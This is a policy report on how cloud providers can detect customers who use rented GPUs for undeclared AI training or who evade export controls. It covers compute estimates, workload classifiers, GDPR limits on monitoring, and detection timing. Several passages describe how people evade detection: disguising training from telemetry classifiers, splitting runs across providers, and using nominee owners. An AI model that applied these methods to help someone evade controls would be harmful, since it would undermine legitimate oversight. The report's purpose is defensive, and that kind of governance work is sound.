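A provider may also need to review a customer whose GPU use changes, even if the account is secure and the customer's owners have stayed the same. Marrick Hydrology, an invented consultancy that forecasts river floods, passes its signup checks in January and declares a research project to simulate floods on 64 GPUs. In June it rents 1,024 H100s for 30 days. It may have won a contract to simulate every river in the country, or it may have started training a large language model for itself or somebody else.

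The provider can't read Marrick's code to find out what Marrick is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* divides the problem into estimating how much computing a customer has used and identifying what kind of work the chips were doing. The estimate takes simple arithmetic, but identifying the kind of work is still a research problem.

### How much training 1,024 GPUs could do

The provider can make the usual estimate from its billing records, assuming 40 percent utilisation (the share of their peak speed that the chips reach):

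- 30 days × 86,400 seconds a day = 2,592,000 seconds
- 1,024 chips × 2,592,000 seconds = 2.65 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or 737,280 chip-hours
- 2.65 × 10^9 chip-seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second = 2.62 × 10^24 operations at full speed
- 2.62 × 10^24 × 0.40 utilisation = about 1.05 × 10^24 operations

The speed given is for an H100 using 16-bit numbers, which developers commonly use in training. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so a customer that trained with those could do up to twice as much computation in the same time.

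Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a short piece of text). By that rule, Marrick could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 2.5 trillion tokens. Its original 64 GPUs would need about 16 months to do the same training.

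Seferis and Fist suggest that providers treat any job of 10^24 operations or more as potential training. That threshold is a hundredth of the 10^26 operations at which President Biden's AI order required reports, so it should catch a single piece of a larger run. Marrick would reach it on day 29 if the provider assumed 40 percent utilisation, but would finish the month just below it if the provider assumed 38 percent.

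Published estimates can also be imprecise. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates in a footnote that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. The formula above gives about 38,000.

Some providers measure how busy the chips are and could use that figure instead of an assumed one. A provider could also avoid the problem by reviewing the order. It should question a customer that orders 16 times as many chips as it declared, whether the customer ends up above or below 10^24.

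### Possible triggers

| Trigger | What Marrick's provider might see | Records it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total chip-hours | 737,280 in a month, against 46,080 for 64 GPUs | Billing only | Does not show whether the chips did one job or fifty |
| Cluster size | A jump from 64 GPUs to 1,024 | Billing only | The customer can split the order |
| Network layout | An order for fast links between servers, then heavy traffic over them | Billing for the links, technical monitoring for the traffic | Some honest work needs fast links too |
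| Length of run | A 30-day rental, perhaps for one unbroken job | Billing for the rental, technical monitoring for the job | The customer can stop and restart from a saved copy |
| Departure from declared purpose | More chips than declared, or a different kind of work | The declaration and billing for size, technical monitoring for the kind of work | Vague declarations are hard to contradict |
| New login locations | Engineers in a country where Marrick has no staff | Login records | Honest staff travel, and evaders can hide where they are |

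Chip-hours and cluster size make the best first test for whether to review a customer, because the provider can read both from its billing records. Outsiders are unlikely to alert the provider to a cluster of 1,000 H100s. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a cluster that size draws about one megawatt, which does not set it apart from other sites that use as much electricity.

The network trigger relies on the assumption that training involves heavy traffic between chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* supports this assumption with theory, public evidence and simple experiments, but warns that new training methods could greatly reduce the traffic. The trigger would be less useful for Marrick, since a flood simulation spread over 1,024 GPUs might also need fast links.

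### Telling training from other work

*Governing Through the Cloud* cites a classifier (a program that sorts workloads by type) that reached 95 percent accuracy on AI workloads. But the paper cautions that researchers ran most of the test workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a provider reports its findings to a regulator. In 2026, several researchers tested classifiers on training they had disguised.

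In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent.

The researchers then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to recognise them. Its accuracy on unfamiliar disguises averaged 95.2 percent, but it caught only 43 to 87 percent of disguised training when the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. One disguise was to run four seconds of training across the boundary between two five-second measurement windows, so that neither window was mostly training.

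These results depend on genuine readings. Marrick could not easily forge them on a virtual machine, because the provider controls the underlying software. On a "bare metal" server, the customer runs all the software, so the provider would need a protected way to take the readings.

A probe on the chip's power cable avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used one with a classifier to distinguish training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on a single H200. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The hardest to detect combined decoy inference with a method that trains only a small set of added parameters. The classifier detected this combination 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent of the time once they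 added a rule that detects the brief dip in power when a model updates its parameters.

Checking whether a chip's current fits the work its operator declared would suit Marrick better. Kimpson (2026) tested this approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using a check that learns only from recordings of declared work. On one H200 running a small model, the check flagged at least 99.9 percent of the measurement windows that contained hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The chip was idle for most of those hours, so the test is weak evidence about false alarms during real work.

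An alarm in Kimpson's system means only that the work is undeclared. If the provider had recorded Marrick's simulations in January, a new kind of simulation in June might also set off the alarm. A dishonest operator could also corrupt the recordings. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the check no longer detected the best-hidden run at all.

Providers could instead meter a whole building's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that, in simulations, detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The method looks for power rising and falling about once a second as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. An operator could blur this rhythm by varying the work in each step, but in small-scale tests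 that took 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result. Other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger the alarm. In a building with many customers, the provider would need separate meters to know whose work it had detected.

Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several GPUs, which suggests that large jobs may be harder to hide. But the largest real cluster in these tests had eight GPUs, far fewer than 1,024. None of the classifiers identifies what a model is for, so training a flood-forecasting model and training a chatbot get the same label. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart, because developers now get better results by using more computing when they run a model.

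### The false-alarm arithmetic

As with stolen accounts, most alerts will be false because evaders are rare. Suppose ten of a provider's 10,000 customers are evading its rules, and its test flags 80 percent of evaders and 2 percent of honest customers:

- 10 × 0.80 = 8 true alerts
- 9,990 × 0.02 = about 200 false alerts

A 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 500 false alerts. Only about one alert in 26 would be correct, a worse ratio than in Nationwide's search for business accounts.

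The published false-alarm rates can't directly replace the 2 percent, because they apply to short periods on single chips. Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06 percent is for 30-second windows. At that rate, a GPU running legitimate work for 30 days, or 86,400 windows, would produce about 2,600 false flags. Kimpson's rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours would become about 116 alarms an hour across 1,024 GPUs, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

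A provider could wait until most of a customer's chips had looked suspicious for several hours before starting a review. That would remove random errors, but it would help less if an honest customer's program resembled training, because the same mistake would probably appear on every chip.

A quick second check can save most of the investigative work. Suppose a full investigation takes 20 hours, while a half-hour check of the customer's bills, network traffic and explanation clears 95 percent of honest customers but also wrongly clears one evader in ten.

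| | Investigate every alert | Quick check first |
|---|---|---|
| Quick checks | None | 208, taking 104 hours |
| Full investigations | 208, taking 4,160 hours | About 17, taking about 340 hours |
| Total staff time | 4,160 hours | About 450 hours |
| Evaders who reach a full investigation | 8 | About 7 |

The provider saves almost 90 percent of the staff time and catches about one fewer evader. However, the second check must use different evidence from the first, because an analyst who looks at the same power readings will probably make the same mistakes.

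The provider could also test only its large customers. If 100 customers rent more than 512 chips and all ten evaders are among them, the same test gives eight true alerts and about two false ones. But evaders who know the cutoff have a reason to stay below it.

### Splitting the work to stay under a threshold

Banks have to report large cash transactions, so criminals split large deposits into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. Seferis and Fist call the cloud version compute structuring. In the United States, structuring cash to avoid a report is a crime even if the money was obtained legally. But renting from three cloud providers is ordinary business, so a provider that notices a customer doing this still has to find out why.

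In the simplest case, Marrick would spread its 1,024 GPUs over four accounts at a single provider. The provider could link the accounts through their owners, payment cards or the traffic between their machines, and add up their GPUs.

Marrick could instead rent 1,024 GPUs for ten days from each of three providers, moving the partly trained model from one to the next. Each provider would count about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, well below 10^24. Each would see a large cluster, a big upload at the start and a big download at the end, but not what happened before or after.

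For this reason, both *Governing Through the Cloud* and Seferis and Fist recommend that providers measure the rate of computing as well as the total. To reach 10^26 operations within three years, a customer must average about 2,700 H100s, however it schedules the work. A trigger at that rate would catch the largest projects but miss Marrick's. Seferis and Fist therefore also propose flagging any job with very fast links between servers. That would probably catch Marrick's ten-day rentals, but also the jobs of many honest AI companies.

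Marrick could also rent about 340 GPUs from each of three providers at once and have the three clusters exchange updates over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that INTELLECT-1's developers trained the model this way and synchronised the machines only once every 38 minutes. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so at that pace each cluster would send about 5.3 terabytes of uncompressed data a day.

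Each provider could see that volume, its timing and the internet addresses at the other end, but couldn't tell from the volume whether Marrick was sending model updates or satellite images of rivers. Developers can also make the exchanges smaller and less frequent, and Seferis and Fist accept that their method would fail if clusters could train almost independently.

Providers have to share information to see a customer's computing use across several clouds. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let providers find out which customers near the threshold also use a lot of computing elsewhere, without showing each other their full customer lists. Seferis and Fist propose that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Providers would have to design either arrangement carefully to comply with competition law.

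*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that splitting work across providers is impractical for the most advanced models. Each generation needs roughly ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer trying to stay below a threshold set just above today's models would need more than ten providers. This is a good argument for a threshold of 10^26 operations, but not for one of 10^24, which a customer could avoid by using three providers.

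All these schemes add up the computing each customer uses. If Marrick used three front companies with different owners on file, it would look like three small customers. Usage reviews therefore still depend on accurate ownership records.

### From an automated question to a pause

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which requires inspectors to investigate but does not prove a violation. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that providers ask customers for explanations, as banks do about suspicious transactions, and limit a customer's chips while investigating. The table shows a possible procedure for Marrick based on those suggestions.

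| Step | What happens | Who decides | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated question | The provider asks why Marrick needs 1,024 GPUs and sets a deadline of three working days | Software, under written rules | None |
| Desk check | An analyst compares the answer with bills, traffic and logins | An analyst outside the sales team | None |
| Request for evidence | Marrick sends its flood contract, and the provider checks its owners again | A compliance manager | No additional chips until Marrick replies |
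| Restriction | The provider cuts Marrick back to 64 GPUs | The head of compliance | Small jobs continue |
| Pause | Marrick saves its work, then the provider stops all its jobs | A senior executive, with legal advice | Everything stops |
| Closure or referral | The provider ends the contract or sends the case to the authorities | The provider for a breach of its terms, the government for a breach of the law | Permanent if the finding stands |

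The more harm a mistake would do, the more senior the person who decides. Pausing 1,024 GPUs for a day would waste about $49,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, and Marrick might miss its deadline. Sometimes the provider would have to skip steps. For example, if it discovered that Marrick had a Chinese parent company, it might need a licence to keep serving Marrick, because 1,024 H100s exceed the November rule's limit.

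Delay also helps an evader, who adds about 3.5 × 10^22 operations each day and will finish the training run before a month-long review ends. The provider should therefore complete the first three steps before it hands over the extra chips, when a wrong suspicion would only make Marrick wait a few days. It would need the later steps mainly for customers whose work changes after the chips are running.

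If the provider confirms Marrick's explanation, it should record the new purpose and the larger number of GPUs, or the same alert will come back next month. It should also give the larger allowance an end date, so that Marrick can't later use 1,024 GPUs for something else without another review.

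## EU data-protection law and continuous monitoring

Ownership files and login records contain information about people, and a company in the EU needs a legal reason to hold it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers "personal data", meaning any information about an identifiable living person.

Suppose Tarnbrook's 1,024 H100s are in an Irish provider's data centre near Dublin. If Tarnbrook's founders sold the company to a Chinese group, the provider would need a US licence to keep serving Tarnbrook. To comply with the November rule, the provider therefore plans to check Tarnbrook's owners every month and record every login by its 30 engineers. The GDPR applies because the provider is based in the EU, even though the founders and engineers are in Britain.

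### Which records are about people

| Record | Personal data? |
|---|---|
| Tarnbrook's name, registration number and parent company | Usually not |
| The founders' names, dates of birth and shareholdings | Yes |
| The engineers' user names, internet addresses and login times | Yes |
| The number of GPUs in use, their hours and their power consumption | Not on their own |
| The name of the engineer who started a particular job | Yes |

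The location of a parent company's headquarters is a fact about a company, but the provider still has to check the founders' shareholdings to establish that Tarnbrook has no parent.

Checking two founders twelve times a year produces 24 records. If 30 engineers each log in ten times a day on 240 days a year, they produce 72,000 login records. Nearly all the personal data would therefore come from login monitoring, the part of the plan with the weaker connection to the US rule.

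### Finding a legal basis

The GDPR allows a company to use personal data only on one of six legal bases: consent, performance of a contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public interest and legitimate interest (European Data Protection Board, *Legal basis*).

Consent would work badly, because people can withdraw it at any time, and an owner with something to hide would do so. The contract basis does not apply, because it covers only contracts with the person concerned, and the provider's contract is with Tarnbrook. The vital interests basis does not apply either, because nobody's life is at stake.

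A US export rule does not by itself let a company rely on "legal obligation" or public interest as its basis for processing personal data. Wünschelbaum notes in *Without Prejudice to What?* that both bases refer expressly to the law of the EU or a member state. Without this limit, any foreign government could authorise the monitoring of people in Europe by passing a law at home. An international agreement could give a foreign demand the force of a legal obligation in the EU, but there doesn't seem to be one for the November rule.

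The provider would therefore probably have to rely on legitimate interests. The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024 on processing of personal data based on Article 6(1)(f) GDPR* (2026), adopted on 10 November, sets out three conditions, all of which the provider must assess and document before it starts:

- it is pursuing a legitimate interest, its own or somebody else's
- it needs the personal data for that interest, and no less intrusive method would work as well
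- the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override that interest

### Applying the test to owners and logins

The provider probably has a legitimate interest in avoiding a US penalty and continuing to buy American chips. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, reports that the final guidelines recognise commercial interests more readily than before.

The provider must define this interest carefully. As the EDPB noted in its October 2024 draft, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about Meta that a commercial company generally cannot claim a legitimate interest in collecting data to help the police prevent or detect crime. Helping the US government catch evaders would therefore probably not qualify as a legitimate interest, but finding out whether the provider itself needs a licence could.

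The ownership check also seems necessary. If the customer is sold, the provider could immediately need a licence, and a monthly search that finds no change adds little personal data. The same search would be hard to justify for a customer with ten GPUs.

Login records are harder to defend as compliance with the export rule, because an engineer's location does not show who owns Tarnbrook. The records could help reveal that Tarnbrook is subletting chips to a Chinese company, but they are more clearly useful for detecting stolen accounts. The EDPB's draft accepts network security as a possible legitimate interest but warns that it does not justify excessive collection.

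The third condition also favours the ownership check. People who rent 1,024 GPUs might expect questions about who owns their company. But the company's engineers did not choose the provider, and a year of their login times and locations could reveal when they work, travel or fall ill. The draft guidelines add that telling people about monitoring does not by itself mean they can reasonably expect it. However, Wery reports that the final guidelines let companies count in their favour safeguards that the GDPR already requires, and discourage authorities from unduly replacing a company's reasonable judgement with their own.

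The monthly ownership check would probably pass the test, but a detailed login history kept only for the export rule might well fail. No court seems to have ruled on a case quite like this.

Even if the provider passes, anyone it monitors can object on grounds relating to their own situation. The provider must then stop unless it can show "compelling" grounds that override the objection. The EDPB's draft gives the example of protecting a business from a severe penalty. A founder's objection to the ownership check would therefore probably fail while Tarnbrook is above the limit. An engineer hiding from a violent former partner would have a much better case against recording her location, and the provider could still record her device and login times.

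### When BIS asks for the file

Suppose BIS asks the provider for Tarnbrook's ownership file and six months of logins. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign authority's order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) explain that the request alone does not justify disclosure. The provider must pass two tests before it discloses the data.

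The provider first needs a legal basis for disclosing the data. The EDPB accepts legitimate interests as that basis only in exceptional circumstances. It also rules out storing personal data in advance for possible use by law enforcement when this is unrelated to the company's own business. If a treaty provides for cooperation only between governments, the provider should generally refer BIS to the Irish authorities.

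The provider also needs a ground for sending the data abroad. This could be a set of binding safeguards or an "adequacy decision", in which the European Commission finds that the receiving country protects personal data well enough. If the provider has neither, the GDPR allows a few exceptions, such as for legal claims. Because these mainly cover occasional transfers, the provider might be able to send one file in a dispute over a licence, but not a monthly report on every customer's staff.

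If the Irish provider is a subsidiary of an American company and BIS asks the parent for the file, Article 48 of the GDPR does not apply. The subsidiary still needs a legal basis and a ground for the transfer before it sends the data to its parent.

These limits may matter less for a licence application. The provider could give BIS the customer's name, the location of its parent's headquarters and the number of chips without naming any individual. It would be harder for the provider to comply if BIS asked which engineers use the chips.

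Occasional reports of crime are also easier to justify. If a thief takes over Tarnbrook's account, the provider could probably give the thief's internet address to the Irish police. The EDPB's draft gives a similar example, in which the victim of a cyberattack shares the attacker's details with the authorities.

### What the provider may keep, and for how long

Purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. If the provider records logins for security, it should not let Tarnbrook's managers use the records to see who starts work late. Before searching the same records for signs of a Chinese subtenant, the provider would have to decide whether that purpose is compatible with security. It would be in a stronger position if it had told the engineers about both purposes at the start.

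Data minimisation requires the provider to collect no more than it needs. For the monthly ownership check, it needs to know who holds the shares and whether the customer has a parent company. A date of birth can help distinguish a founder from somebody with the same name on a sanctions list, but a new passport scan every month would add almost nothing.

The GDPR sets no general retention period, so the provider must justify one for each kind of record. US export rules generally require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years, but that is not a legal obligation under EU law. The provider could easily defend a five-year retention period for a note that Tarnbrook had no parent company on 1 June, but would struggle to defend it for 360,000 login records.

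The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) advise online platforms that check users' ages to avoid methods that identify users unambiguously and not to store their ages permanently. A cloud provider has a better reason to keep the result of an ownership check, because it may later have to prove that it did the check. That is a weaker reason for keeping the identity documents.

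### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave lenders a score that predicted whether a person would repay a loan. After a lender turned down a woman's loan application, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

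In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, neither company might have had to answer for the decision, because the lender could say it did not know how the score worked and the agency could say it had not refused the loan. The EDPB's draft notes that, under the same ruling, Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent, but not decisions that rely only on a legitimate interest.

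Cloud providers may buy fraud scores in much the same way. Suppose a freelance programmer rents eight GPUs, a software vendor scores her account as probably stolen, and the provider closes it automatically. If she loses her work and income, the effect may well be significant enough for Article 22 to apply. After SCHUFA, both the vendor and the provider might be responsible for an automated decision.

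Tarnbrook is in a weaker position because Article 22 protects people, not companies. Closing its account would not usually be a decision about an individual, but locking out a named engineer might be covered if it affected her job. An automated request to log in again is probably too minor to be covered in either case.

The provider can avoid most of the problem by having an employee review the evidence before suspending an individual's account. The employee must have the authority and time to disagree with the score. If employees approve every alert in a few seconds, the provider is still drawing strongly on the score.

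### Who can still search the ownership registers

The monthly check also depends on what the provider can look up. In 2018 the EU required member states to let anyone see who ultimately owned the companies registered there. Luxembourg put this information in a public register, and the body that ran it refused requests from a beneficial owner and a company, Sovim, to restrict access. A Luxembourg court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU requirement was valid.

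On 22 November 2022 the Court struck down the rule giving the public access to the register. According to *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection* (Allioui, 2026), the Court accepted that public access served a legitimate aim and could help achieve it, but held that it seriously interfered with privacy and went further than strictly necessary. An earlier version of the law had limited access to people with a legitimate interest. The Court held that difficulty in defining that interest did not justify opening the register to everyone. The Court's adviser in the case had thought the risk of profiling was limited, partly because users could not search the register by a person's name.

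Many registers then closed to the public. Kyckr sells register data, and its *CJEU Shareholder Data Opinion* reports that only a third were publicly accessible and that legitimate-interest access was just being introduced at the end of 2025. A 2024 EU directive gives this access to journalists, campaign groups and others, including people who are likely to do business with a company and want to avoid links to money laundering. A cloud provider could try to claim access on that last ground, but its real purpose would be to comply with US export controls, and Tarnbrook is already its customer.

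The Court extended its reasoning to ordinary shareholders in September 2026. Seventeen minority shareholders had challenged a Latvian law that put shareholders' names, identity numbers and holdings online, where anyone could download them in bulk. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026) holds that EU law bars the unconditional online publication of such data. The ruling could make the US affiliates rule harder to apply if it returns, because that rule adds up minority stakes.

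The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, criticises the Court for assuming that the public does not need this information because the authorities, banks and lawyers are responsible for fighting money laundering. That reasoning does not fit cloud providers well, because they have a use for the information but no role in the EU's anti-money-laundering system. The provider can still look Tarnbrook up in the UK's public register, but it might have to ask a customer in Luxembourg for proof.

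### Banks have a duty that cloud providers lack

A bank in Dublin that re-checks Tarnbrook's owners can rely on legal obligation as its legal basis, because EU law expressly requires banks to keep customer information up to date. The bank does not need a balancing test for each check, and the founders cannot use the right to object to stop the checks. Banks can also consult the ownership registers.

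No EU law in force appears to impose a similar duty on companies that rent out AI chips. EU law does require online marketplaces to collect and check details about their traders, and it requires domain-name registries to verify who registers a name. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* lists a Cloud and AI Development Act and a revised Cybersecurity Act among the EU's current proposals. It is unclear whether either will require cloud providers to identify their customers' owners.

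The EDPB accepts that online platforms' general duty to protect children can count as a legal obligation, if the data use is necessary and proportionate. An EU law requiring large compute providers to know who controls their customers might likewise provide a legal basis for ownership checks, even if the law were broadly worded. But it would also revive some of the cost and privacy objections made to the 2024 US proposal.

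The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data and changed Article 22. By March 2026 the member states' draft had dropped both changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights group EDRi. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position the member states agreed in October keeps the existing definition. Final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, so the current GDPR rules still apply to the Dublin provider.

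### Designs that use less personal data

The provider could get much of what it wants with fewer records about people.

| Design | What the provider would hold | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Company-level check | The parent's name and headquarters, and the date of the check | Links between companies that share an owner or director |
| List matching | Only the shareholders who appear on a restricted-party list | The ability to search old files when the government lists a new name |
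| Outside certificate | A statement from an auditor that no covered parent exists | The chance to examine the evidence itself |
| Coded logins | "User 14" instead of an engineer's name | The ability to identify a suspect without Tarnbrook's help |
| Short retention | Full login records for a few months, then monthly totals by country | Recognition of a banned customer who returns later |
| Machine data first | Chip counts for everyone, personal details only after a warning sign | Early notice of a sale or a stolen account when usage looks normal |

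The September ruling supports list matching. The Court suggested that a country could enforce sanctions by disclosing only the shareholders who are on sanctions lists. However, somebody has to hold the full list of shareholders to compare it with the sanctions lists. If the provider deletes the names that don't match, it must ask Tarnbrook for them again whenever the government adds a name to a sanctions list.

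Coded logins give the least protection against a dishonest customer. Tarnbrook would hold the list matching codes to names, so the provider would have to rely on Tarnbrook to identify "User 14", even if Tarnbrook were selling access. The records might also still fall under the GDPR. Janes (2025), in *Top EU Court Says Pseudonymized Data Is Still Personal*, reports a Court of Justice ruling that comments could still be personal data after an organisation had replaced the commenters' names with codes. This depends largely on whether the company holding the records could reasonably identify the people, and an internet address next to the code makes that easier.

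The Dublin provider could combine several of these designs. It could count chips for every customer and check parent companies monthly only for customers near the limit. It could delete full login records after, say, six months unless an investigation was open. When a register showed a new shareholder or a login looked stolen, an employee could open the personal details and record why. This combination would still catch Tarnbrook's sale if the register showed it. It would be less likely to catch a reseller who stayed below the limit and whose logins looked normal, because nobody would have a reason to open the reseller's file.

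## What each design catches and what it costs

The table compares four designs for re-checking customers, and a combination of them, against five ways restricted users could evade the checks. The combination uses event-driven and usage-triggered reviews for every customer, plus a full yearly review of the large ones. Nobody seems to have tested these designs against each other on real cloud customers, so the entries are judgements based on the cases from banking, chip leasing and account fraud.

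| Evasion | Signup-only check | Periodic refresh | Event-driven review | Usage-triggered review | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden sale of the company | Misses it | Catches it late, if a record shows it | Catches it early, if an alert arrives | Misses it unless use changes too | Catches it if any record shows it |
| Nominee owner from the start | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | May raise suspicion | May raise suspicion |
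| Resale by the account holder | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Sometimes catches it | Sometimes catches it |
| Account takeover | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if the thief changes security or contact details | Often catches it | Often catches it |
| Splitting across providers | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |

### Why the designs succeed or fail

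After Tarnbrook's founders sold the company, its engineers kept logging in and using the same 1,024 GPUs, so a usage trigger would not have fired. A refresh would have found the new holding company at the next review, and an alert from the companies register could have led the provider to it sooner. Both depend on a record of the sale. Singapore's register listed Swiftdata as Megaspeed's new owner, but left it unclear who was behind Swiftdata.

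A nominee can show the same genuine passport and the same register entry at every review. Avellar and Grunewald rate even enhanced ownership checks as only moderately effective, partly because automated screening platforms may have incomplete or outdated data. A later check does better if it uses new evidence, as Monzo's did when it compared existing customers with a fraud database. An order that looks too big for the company may also raise suspicion. Megaspeed, for example, had $5.7 million in cash before it imported billions of dollars' worth of hardware. But Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business.

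New evidence can also be false. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved putting serial-number stickers on non-working replicas of the missing servers, and one defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

Someone who resells access will pass any check of their own identity. A GPU provider could catch some resellers by comparing accounts, as Anthropic did, but it would probably catch fewer because it sees less of what its customers do.

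Providers need to detect account takeovers much faster. The intruder in the AWS case was mining cryptocurrency within ten minutes, and AWS noticed the unusual network and location. Storm-2949 replaced its victims' second authentication factor. An event-driven review could help against such thieves if the provider treated that change as an event and contacted the customer through a phone number it had on file before the change.

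When a customer splits its work across providers, each provider may have an accurate file on the customer and still not see the full workload. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* reports that newer training methods often cut the communication between clusters by as much as a factor of 500, which makes splitting more practical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if such methods keep improving, the largest training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade. More reviews at one provider do little to catch split workloads unless providers also share information.

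A check can be worthwhile even if some people get around it. Avellar and Grunewald argue that it only has to make evasion harder. A reseller who must keep hundreds of accounts looking unrelated has more work than one who can put everything in a single account.

### What the cases share and where they differ

In most of these cases, the decisive change came after the first check. Customer A had been with Nationwide for almost six years when the furlough fraud began. Megaspeed belonged to a gaming group until 2023, and the Microsoft customers whose keys were stolen were presumably genuine when they signed up. INF Tech is an exception, because Indosat knew who the user was from the start.

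Another party often held the most useful information. HMRC knew who was claiming furlough money, Malaysian corporate records showed that Megaspeed's subsidiary had pledged equipment to an Alibaba company, and Indosat held the file on INF Tech. Some of the people behind the Claude accounts had already appeared on other companies' services. Asking customers the same questions again would not have revealed any of this.

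The cases differ in whether the customer lied. Customer A made fraudulent claims, and Anthropic accuses the companies behind the Claude accounts of fraud. Megaspeed denies breaking export controls, and nobody seems to have hidden INF Tech's identity. The holders of the stolen accounts were honest but did not know what was happening. Asking customers who owns the company or uses the account would work well if they are honest and forgot to report a change, but poorly if they lie or don't know the answer.

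The law also differed. Nationwide had a legal duty to keep its files current, whereas Anthropic was mainly enforcing its own terms. INF Tech's lease appears to have been lawful when reported, but a lease of that size to a Chinese company would now need a US licence. Banking therefore offers the best evidence on how firms neglect required reviews, but weaker evidence on what a cloud provider would find if it did them properly.

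### How long detection takes

Suppose a provider reviews a customer every T months. If the customer's ownership is equally likely to change at any point between reviews, the provider finds the change after T/2 months on average. An owner who knows the schedule can sell just after a review, so that the provider doesn't find the change for almost T months.

Now suppose the provider adds a trigger, such as an alert from a companies register. The trigger fires with probability p after a lag of d months, and the next scheduled refresh catches any change it misses:

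average delay = pd + (1 − p)T/2

With yearly reviews (T = 12), a trigger that works 60 percent of the time (p = 0.6) and a lag of half a month (d = 0.5), this gives:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 12/2 = 0.3 + 2.4 = 2.7 months

Yearly reviews alone take 6 months on average to find a change. The values of p and d are assumptions, since no provider has published real ones. Detection times also vary widely around the average, because the provider finds 60 percent of the changes in about two weeks and takes around six months to find the rest.

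The next table compares these delays with training runs of one and three months, assuming that the run starts on the day of the change and that every review recognises the change.

| Design | Average delay | Average delay if the change comes just after a review | Chance of detection before a one-month run ends | Chance of detection before a three-month run ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signup-only check | Never found | Never found | 0% | 0% |
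| Refresh every five years | 30 months | Almost 60 months | 2% | 5% |
| Refresh every year | 6 months | Almost 12 months | 8% | 25% |
| Refresh every three months | 1.5 months | Almost 3 months | 33% | 100% |
| Trigger plus yearly refresh | 2.7 months | 5.1 months | 63% | 70% |
| Trigger plus refresh every three months | 0.9 months | 1.5 months | 73% | 100% |

Eleven out of twelve one-month runs would therefore finish before a yearly refresh caught them. With the trigger added, more than a third still would. The table also leaves out the time the provider needs to investigate and cut off the chips.

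A refresh is more likely to work against longer training runs. Seferis and Fist put a typical frontier run at about 100 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the training time of leading language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. A yearly refresh would fall within a nine-month run three times out of four. But evaders who train smaller models can still finish in weeks.

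Real delays can be longer than any in the table except those for a five-year refresh. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 19 months after the sale to Swiftdata. The Swiftdata sale may have been harmless, so the 19 months measure only how long a supplier kept selling after an event that could have prompted questions.

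A refresh that checks only identity and ownership documents would never find a nominee whose papers stay consistent, a willing reseller or a customer that splits its work among providers. It would also miss most stolen accounts, because the rightful holder would pass. T hardly matters for these evasions, because a provider could repeat the same check every week and still miss them.

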